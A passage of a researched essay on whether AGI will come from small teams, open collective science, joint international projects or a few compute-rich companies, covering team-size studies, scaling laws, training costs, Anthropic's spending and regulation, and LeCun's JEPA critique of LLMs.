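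Neural networks were already a crowded field in 2014, and they are far more so now. But Byrnes expects the decisive idea to come from research that attracts little money or attention, where a lone discovery is more likely. The memory papers have three authors each, so a discovery doesn't always need a large team. If any one of these teams had given up, somebody else would probably have had the idea fairly soon, which makes a long lead unlikely in a busy field.

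### More than one head can hold

A second argument is that AI now draws on more knowledge than a few people can master. The economist Benjamin Jones made the general case in a 2009 paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but specialists need colleagues who know the rest.

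Jones tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. He followed individual inventors from one patent to the next and looked up the ages of many of them. Inventors' age at first patent rose by roughly 0.6 years per decade. They also became less likely to switch technical fields and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields where a new patent built on a longer chain of earlier ones, as his theory predicts.

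Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi had found the same trend on a much larger scale in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). They analysed 19.9 million research papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 over a shorter period.

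Teams also came to produce more of the influential work. In 1955 a team's paper in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper, a ratio that rose to 2.1 by 2000. In the 1950s the most-cited papers were more likely to have a single author, but by the end of the period a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect at least 1,000 citations. Self-citations didn't explain the gap, but promising projects may attract more people, so citations alone don't prove that adding people improves a paper.

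This is good evidence against the idea of a lone inventor, but the average of 3.5 authors in 2000 is far smaller than a research community. A team of ten would have been almost three times that size. Defending LeCun's position requires adding that each team relies on hundreds of others, which is true of nearly all science and does little to predict who will finish first.

The burden of knowledge may also be lighter in AI than in most sciences, because much of the older work is no longer used. When Carmack took up the subject in 2019, he asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, what to read. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that Sutskever gave him about forty papers and said that anyone who really learned them would know 90 per cent of what mattered. A newcomer could study forty papers properly in a year, though the missing ideas may be in the other 10 per cent.

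The best-known evidence in favour of small teams is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and measured whether each one had displaced the work it built on. The measure counts three kinds of later paper:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

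Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new work but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 papers cite only the new work, 20 cite it together with its sources and 20 cite only the sources, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A value near 1 means readers have stopped going back to the older literature, while a value near −1 means they treat the new work as an addition to it.

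As teams grew from one member to fifty, their papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. Choice of topic explained only a small part of the drop. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. A 1987 paper by three physicists on why sandpiles and other systems drift towards sudden avalanches scored 0.86. The 1995 paper that reported one of the first Bose-Einstein condensates, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, scored −0.58, although the discovery it reported won a Nobel Prize.

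A paper with a long reference list has more chances to be cited alongside one of its references, so its score on this measure may fall for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Even so, the pattern fits McCarthy's joke about needing the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project. If AGI needs a new paradigm, a small team may be more likely to produce it. Large teams were better at developing existing ideas, and Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that science needs both small and large teams.

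### Whether intelligence itself is collective

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made a more philosophical argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, responding to people who expect a machine to improve itself until it far surpasses humans. He argued that intelligence comes from a brain working with a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what makes people capable is stored outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people.

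To support this, he pointed to the lives of exceptional people. If brainpower were the main limit on what someone could achieve, the people with the highest IQs would regularly solve problems that had defeated everyone else, yet most of them lead fairly ordinary lives. He also observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He argued that if superhuman AI is ever created, civilisation as a whole will create it, over a long time. He thought science already improves itself in the way people imagine AI would, and it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially.

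Yudkowsky replied within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He argued that a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't become a scientist, so the brain must matter a great deal even when the culture is the same. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, which had come out that year. It studied no human games, yet within days it surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over thousands of years.

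Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world. An AI that wanted to learn about medicine would need experiments, which take time and equipment. The more basic problem with using Chollet's argument against small teams is that a research team can already use the books, software and chips of the civilisation around it. Nobody has built a superior intelligence so far, but that is equally true of large organisations, and it was once true of aeroplanes. Chollet gives a good reason to doubt that a machine cut off from the world would get very far, but this doesn't settle who could build the machine. He has been pursuing AGI himself since early 2025 at Ndea, a small laboratory he co-founded.

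### Whether open research moves everyone faster

The fourth argument is that researchers ought to work openly. LeCun warned in a January 2026 New York Times interview that American companies were publishing less and could lose their lead to Chinese rivals that still shared their models. "This is a disaster," he said in the interview, which DT Next reprinted as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end*. "If everyone is open, the field as a whole progresses faster."

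He believes the necessary science doesn't exist yet. In 2020 he explained that a few months' lead over Google was worth little to Facebook, because neither company knew how to build what it wanted. If outsiders worked out how, Facebook could use their discovery too. Publishing also let the company influence what academics worked on and helped it hire, because the best scientists wouldn't join a lab that forbade them to talk about their work.

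Facebook could afford to share its laboratory's work because it made its money elsewhere. LeCun said that Facebook's ability to put the laboratory's technology into its services multiplied the technology's value, and he boasted to Popular Science that a working idea could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. A rival with the same code had no such audience. But when a company sells access to the model itself, a competitor that learns its methods can sell the same thing.

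LeCun's claim also begins with a condition, "if everyone is open". But each laboratory does best when all the others publish and it doesn't, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's institute planned. A laboratory can therefore agree that openness would speed up the field and still withhold its own work. As more laboratories do this, those that still publish give away more than they get back.

Recent history doesn't show whether AI advances faster when companies publish their research. Semafor suggested that the AI boom might slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when companies gave brilliant academics immense resources and let them publish immediately. Yet progress stayed rapid after the leading companies became more secretive. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests new models, told the New York Times that progress was "not slowing down". The strongest public models at the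 end of 2026 came from American companies that keep their best methods secret. But spending on computers also rose enormously over those years, and may have made up for much of the work duplicated because of secrecy. We can't tell whether open publication would have produced faster progress with the same budgets.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that open publication speeds up progress, and open publication worries him for that reason.

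### A billion dollars for a new paradigm

LeCun left Meta (formerly Facebook) in November 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. By March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Carmack raised about a fiftieth as much. AMI's investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Starting such a company seems an odd step for someone who thinks no single company can solve the problem.

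LeCun says he left because the work no longer fitted in at Meta. It began as a project inside FAIR with Mark Zuckerberg's support, but the company shifted its priorities to catching up with competitors. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a new unit drew FAIR into its short-term goals in 2025, and talk of restricting publications gave LeCun another reason to leave. He told an audience in June 2026 that he had realised he could "raise enough money to keep this going", Observer reported.

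He also thinks the large companies are all pursuing LLMs, which he doesn't expect to lead to human-level intelligence, and he complains of a "herd effect" that leaves little room for anything else. This qualifies his 2015 position considerably. A community of many thousands won't find a new paradigm if nearly all of its members are improving the old one, so someone has to leave and start separately. Carmack gave almost the same reason for working outside the big laboratories.

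LeCun hasn't said that AMI Labs will build human-level AI by itself, and he told the June audience that such AI was "not going to happen next year". AMI Labs states on its website that it wants to build the future of AI with industry and academics, "via open publications and open source". However, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that the company would open-source only some of its technology.

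For most of its first year, AMI published little that was clearly its own. Its researchers' papers mostly dated from their previous jobs, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). That changed in October 2026, when Zhang, Terver and colleagues released a planning method and its code with *H-JEPA* (2026). All five authors list AMI as an affiliation, and four also list a university or public research institute.

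A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable details. Zhang and colleagues stacked several of these models. The top one predicts furthest ahead and makes a rough plan, and each model below turns part of the plan into more detailed steps. In a simulated maze, a three-level stack guided a four-legged robot to its goal in 73 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for a single model, and needed less computation for planning. A fourth level didn't help. In a block-pushing task, adding a third level made the results worse, probably because the training recordings were too short.

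These small experiments are a very long way from AGI, but they show how much a team of five can borrow. The lowest level of the stack is a model from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which has only 15 million parameters and can be trained on a single GPU. The recordings of real robots came from DROID, a public collection. About a month later, *WARP-JEPA* (2026) addressed the slowest part of the finished stack, its planner. The original planner starts from 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. The newer method proposes a set of plans in one pass and picks the best. LeCun says open publication makes this kind of quick follow-up possible.

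His former employer also still shares some of its research. In the same week as the AMI paper, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, described a much larger model of the same family, with 8 billion parameters. The team, based at FAIR with partners at universities in Montreal, trained it on 23 public datasets containing 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and released every trained version along with the code. Researchers in this field also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's three senior authors, joined AMI at about the same time, French Tech Journal reported.

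LeCun has therefore acted mostly in line with what he said in 2015. He is trying to start a new paradigm with a small company and expects others to help complete it. Staying consistent will be harder if AMI discovers something its investors would rather keep secret.

### Proposals for a joint project

If building artificial general intelligence takes a collective effort anyway, governments could organise it as one. Many proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison in February 2025, when she announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That plan would pool computing power for scientists and companies to use on their own projects.

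Others want a shared institution with its own researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one in January 2025 in *Building CERN for AI*. It would pool staff, money and computers to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, and would admit trusted countries from outside the European Union. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he favoured a "CERN for AGI", in which scientists from many countries would work together on the last and most dangerous steps. He also wanted a separate body to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The European Commission has started something much smaller, a research network called RAISE, which it launched in November 2025 with €107 million for the pilot phase.

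LeCun supports a looser arrangement. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, an attempt to train one large model in many places at once. The AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI, runs the project. LeCun explained the method in a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). Each country, university or company trains the model on its own data with its own computers. It keeps the data and sends only the model's updated parameters, which the project combines with everyone else's.

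A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Chips in a single data centre exchange such updates within seconds, so a scattered project has to exchange them far less often or pay for much faster connections. Parameters can also reveal some of a model's training text, so keeping the data local doesn't fully protect it.

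Tapestry's opening workshop, held in Paris in May 2026, drew participants from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan, Vietnam and elsewhere, along with chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. LeCun argues that such a collaboration could surpass companies' private models. But Tapestry is meant to produce an LLM, which he considers the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He supports it mainly so that countries needn't depend on a few American and Chinese companies for their information. He also sees room for international work on the next paradigm, but Tapestry isn't designed to find it.

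Speed is a serious problem for any project that begins with a treaty. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in 1949, CERN's convention took effect in 1954, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. Those eight years are longer than Carmack thought it would probably take for someone to build a toddler-level AI. CERN's founders also knew what they wanted to build. If AGI still lacks its central ideas, a large institution might spend its budget on the approach that most of its members already favour, continuing the herd behaviour LeCun described.

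Supporters of joint projects disagree about secrecy. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A laboratory working on AGI might find something too dangerous to publish, and secrets get harder to keep as more governments have a right to know them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that when a company releases a model in an uncontrolled way, what happens next is "entirely out of your hands". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that LeCun accused Amodei in November 2026 of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on them. LeCun thinks the dangers are widely overstated, but if he is wrong, Amodei's motives won't matter much.

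A single project that succeeded would also hold a great deal of power, and international membership doesn't guarantee that the members would share it. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought proposed in 2025 that an AGI project could copy Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network. Countries had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with about 61 per cent. The United States might accept such terms for AGI, but its partners would be paying for a project they couldn't control. Tapestry avoids this problem because anyone could take the finished model and adapt it, but that also means nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

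## The case that only a few very large companies can build it

Unlike LeCun, supporters of the third position think a big company can build AGI by itself. They also think hardly anyone else can. In their view, developers already have a method that works. A model's ability grows with compute, data and engineering, so whoever can pay for enough of all three can reach AGI without waiting for the rest of the field.

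Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that more than a decade of evidence supported AI's scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. If the laws held for another year or two, he expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes a post by Peter Gostev of the model-ranking company Arena AI, who wrote that any new breakthrough in ability "probably came from throwing more compute at it".

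Supporters seldom say outright that only a few very large companies can build AGI, but rely on the cost to imply it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

### How returns to scale work

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a simplified account of the method in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). A developer builds a large computer and uses it for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), then bring out abilities already hidden in the model.

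Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's main test text has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next word or word fragment a probability of about 37 per cent (e^−0.99), and a model with a loss of 0.8 gives it about 45 per cent.

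In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and seven colleagues measured how loss falls as compute grows. When they increased the size of the model and the amount of text in the right proportions, the loss *L* followed the compute *C* closely:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run would get a loss about 29 per cent lower than one that spends $1 million, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20). The real curve eventually flattens, because no amount of compute can remove all of the loss, and later researchers added a fixed term for the part that remains.

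These are steeply diminishing returns, but the case for giant companies is that even a small drop in loss can bring important new abilities. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cut the loss by only 8 per cent, but Pachocki says GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, while GPT-3.5 could mainly hold a fluent conversation. Below 0.8, he reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He also says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A company that can't afford the next factor of ten might therefore miss an important ability.

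By the same formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only about 12 per cent higher, and better methods can close that gap. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the smaller company would match the leader's present model in about two years, though by then the leader would have a better one. The scaling law therefore gives the richest company a lead, but others could still reach AGI later unless the leader used its own AGI to stop them.

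Some better methods may be hard to find without a large computer. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, might save about 10 per cent at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small team that tried it on a few chips could easily decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

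### The final run and the spending around it

The quoted cost of a model is often only the cost of the final training run, which produces the released version. Before that, developers run many smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it went on final runs.

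Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their accounts before selling shares. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's research compute spending and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because one video model may account for about 40 per cent of the company's training costs. Without its video models, the figure would be about 12 per cent.

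A company that learns from the leaders should be able to skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. But if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of what it first cost. This possibility seriously weakens the claim that only the big companies can build AGI, though they would still have a good chance of building it first.

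A laboratory also has to pay staff and serve users. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of the same two Chinese companies and Anthropic, in millions of dollars. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
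| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic now spends about that total every quarter on compute alone. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In the first half of 2026, 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest, about $6.5 billion, went on training, research and free users.

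Companies have promised to spend even more. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

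Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be canceled, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The computers will also serve customers, whose payments are supposed to cover much of the bill, so the total shouldn't be read as the price of AGI. A later version of the filing raised it to $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The payments due through 2030 still average more than $100 billion a year.

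A company doesn't need to have this money already. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted 5.75 per cent interest, while those without it, who are also repaid later, asked for 8.5 per cent.

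Borrowing on this scale depends on fast-growing sales and suppliers willing to share the risk. A ten-person team with a brilliant idea and no customers would struggle to get such a loan. Still, Anthropic was a startup in 2021, so it is possible for a new company to grow into one that can raise this much money.

### Staff and author lists

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At that size, the company puts in Turing's 3,000 person-years of work in about seven months. But many of its employees sell the product, keep it running or handle legal work, and a laboratory with no customers wouldn't need them.

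Author lists have grown even faster. The 2018 paper on GPT-1, which OpenAI trained for about a month on eight GPUs, had four authors. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31. The 2023 report on GPT-4 credited about 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000.

An author list records whom a company chose to credit. It suggests how many kinds of work go into a modern model. The GPT-4 report, for example, has separate groups for tasks such as pretraining, vision, evaluation and deployment. But a list doesn't show how long anyone worked. If 3,000 people each worked on Gemini 2.5 for only a month, the total would be 250 person-years. Customs for giving credit also change, and a company that wants to keep its staff has good reason to be generous. The lists also leave out most of the people who designed the chips, labelled data or wrote the earlier papers. So the growth in author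 lists doesn't show that a later model needed 3,000 people, or that 3,000 were enough.

### Models trained with under 10^26 operations

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, weakens part of the case for giant companies. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities.

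A LessWrong user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the limit includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that many of the models used "considerably less". Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, such as Fable and Mythos, might have used more.

Denain and Wu give a formula for turning operations into dollars:

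cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for the H800, the same as the H100's. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and they assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. In March 2026 they assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations take about 112 million GPU-hours, or roughly 52,000 chips running for ninety days, and cost about $225 million. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from about $120 million to about $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If half the operations went on it at 10 per cent utilisation, the $225 million estimate would rise to about $390 million. Prices may also have risen since March. Hindustan Times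 reported that Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and paid much more for short-term computing than under its long contracts.

Even so, $225 million is about two days of Anthropic's compute spending in that quarter. AMI Labs could pay for four such runs with the money it has raised, if it spent it on nothing else. Carmack's $20 million would cover less than a tenth of one. Many organisations could afford a single run of this size, including governments, large universities and hundreds of ordinary companies, so the cost of the final run can't be keeping them out.

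The cost of research keeps out far more of them. If a final run of $225 million were 9.6 per cent of research compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $2.3 billion. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Karthik Tadepalli uses a simple formula for this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

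progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with the same research staff as a rival but a hundredth of its compute would advance about an eighth as fast (100^−0.45). With a hundredth of both the staff and the compute, it would advance a hundredth as fast. Tadepalli applies the formula to changes inside one company, so it is only a rough guide to competition between companies. The formula also assumes that progress comes steadily from many experiments, and Carmack and Byrnes would object that a few missing ideas matter far more.

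Kaplan's figures also show that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. It also takes compute, so the big companies keep an advantage, but a bigger pretraining run no longer reliably gives a more able model.

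Anthropic may have an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish admitted that publishing the figure hurt the company competitively. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used for training. Many earlier arguments about who could afford to compete relied on those outside estimates.

### What money bought xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, several of them experienced researchers from the leading laboratories. The company released its first Grok model that November. In 2024 it fitted out a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in about four months, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model got the top score on some widely used tests of ability. A newcomer with enough money and known methods could therefore reach the frontier in just over two years. This is good evidence for the large-company view, and it counts against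 the view that long experience or a secret insight is necessary.

Staying there proved harder. At least six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX absorbed xAI, and others left later. On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

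A supporter of scaling could answer that xAI had fewer chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that xAI had computing power equal to 615,000 H100s in December 2025, compared with 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI. On those figures, the company with the least compute of the four fell behind, as the scaling law would suggest. The loss of so many founders may have mattered more, but one company's history isn't enough to tell.

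Meta is a harder case for the scaling view. Its AI laboratory had the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s, and the estimates for both companies are uncertain enough that it may have had more than Anthropic. Yet Second Thoughts judged in 2026 that Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model, and blamed dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership. If so, Meta's money and chips were not enough without people who could use them well.

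Musk's SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But it also rents computing capacity to its rival Anthropic, which has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit. SpaceX may have sensible commercial reasons for the deal, but a company that was sure it could use its spare chips to build the best model would probably want to keep them.

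### Rules for a handful of developers

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation that would work best if only a few companies could build AGI. He proposes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each laboratory with much the same access as employees. He also wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and would have to meet safety requirements before going further.

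Amodei argues that the rules must be law because voluntary steps by single companies are not enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work. If its competitors carry on as before, the main effect will be to shorten Anthropic's lead by six weeks.

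Amodei doesn't claim that only a few companies will ever be able to build powerful AI, and he mentions "a sizable number of actors" that can. But his proposals would be much harder to apply to many developers than to a few. If each developer needed ten embedded evaluators, five developers would need 50. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligence, and even 10,000 of them would need 100,000 evaluators. The ban that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose instead would depend even more on there being few capable developers, because it would fail if the government missed one.

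Cheaper training is the most immediate threat to the assumption. Lawmakers often use compute to decide which models a rule covers, and Anthropic had supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for California's AI safety law. McCandlish now says a rule based on that number alone would miss some very capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Renting the compute for a run of that size would cost about $22 million under the middle assumptions above, close to what Carmack raised for his startup. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would drop below the new limit in about two years.

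Followers could also add to the number of developers without ever taking the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, for instance through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The article concludes that a slowdown in the United States would slow its followers too, since they would have less to copy. The leading companies therefore have some control over everyone else's pace, but a dangerous ability might still spread half a year after it first appeared. Some followers also release open-weight models, which would spread it further.

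A new paradigm would weaken this approach the most. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI would need about 2 × 10^22 operations, so even Anthropic's lower limit, which is 500 times higher, would not cover it.

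## Why some researchers expect a long road

The large companies' plans depend on the present method getting them most of the way to AGI. Many researchers doubt that it will, or expect the remaining work to take decades. A small team might supply the missing idea if that is what AGI requires, but it would struggle if the remaining work is years of testing and repair.

### What LeCun thinks LLMs lack

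LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field, but he thinks "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still missing. Carmack expects a similar number, fewer than six, but LeCun thinks they will be much harder to find than Carmack does. He dismisses the idea that ten people working in secret could do it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains to James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, what he thinks is missing.

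LeCun starts with prediction. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but no program can do the same for every possible frame of a video. Even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Much of the detail is also unpredictable, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. Some researchers have cut pictures into small squares and treated the squares like words, but LeCun thinks this works poorly.

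Scientists deal with the same problem by leaving out details. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun's JEPA models are meant to learn this kind of simplification. One network, the encoder, turns the input into a summary, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the next summary. Researchers train the two together, but if the encoder produces the same summary for every input, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. LeCun says the main difficulty is preventing this.

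He also wants machines to plan with a world model, which predicts the next state of the world *s* from the present state and an action *a*:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A program with such a model can simulate sequences of actions, compare the predicted results with its goal and carry out the best sequence. With ten possible actions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million sequences, so the program needs an efficient way to search them. LeCun argues that a pure LLM produces one word after another and doesn't search at all. He acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He considers this a primitive form of search, and would rather have machines search among abstract states than among strings of words.

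His remaining complaint is that companies pay experts to write answers for their models to learn from, but these answers can't cover every question people might ask. A system that seemed brilliant may therefore fail on a slightly unusual version of a familiar question. Children manage with far less instruction. In July 2026 LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

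A four-year-old and a large language model have taken in similar amounts of data. The child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and LeCun has estimated in talks that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which gives a total of about 10^14 bytes. A model that reads 30 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of about four bytes each also takes in about 10^14 bytes. LeCun's argument therefore depends mainly on what the child's data contain. People blind from birth also grow up to reason well, so vision can't be essential, but they still learn about objects by touching them and moving around.

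In April 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown University that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He called choosing actions without such predictions very bad and possibly dangerous. Programmers were already relying on such agents by then. In software, an agent can run a program, read the error message and undo the change, so it often doesn't need to predict the result, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop. LeCun's criticism has therefore held up much better for robots than for programming.

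He said at Brown that, "at the very best," researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He told Manyika that a good idea can take five to thirty years to go from a first paper to changing an industry, and gave deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, as an example.

### Each nine takes as much work as the last

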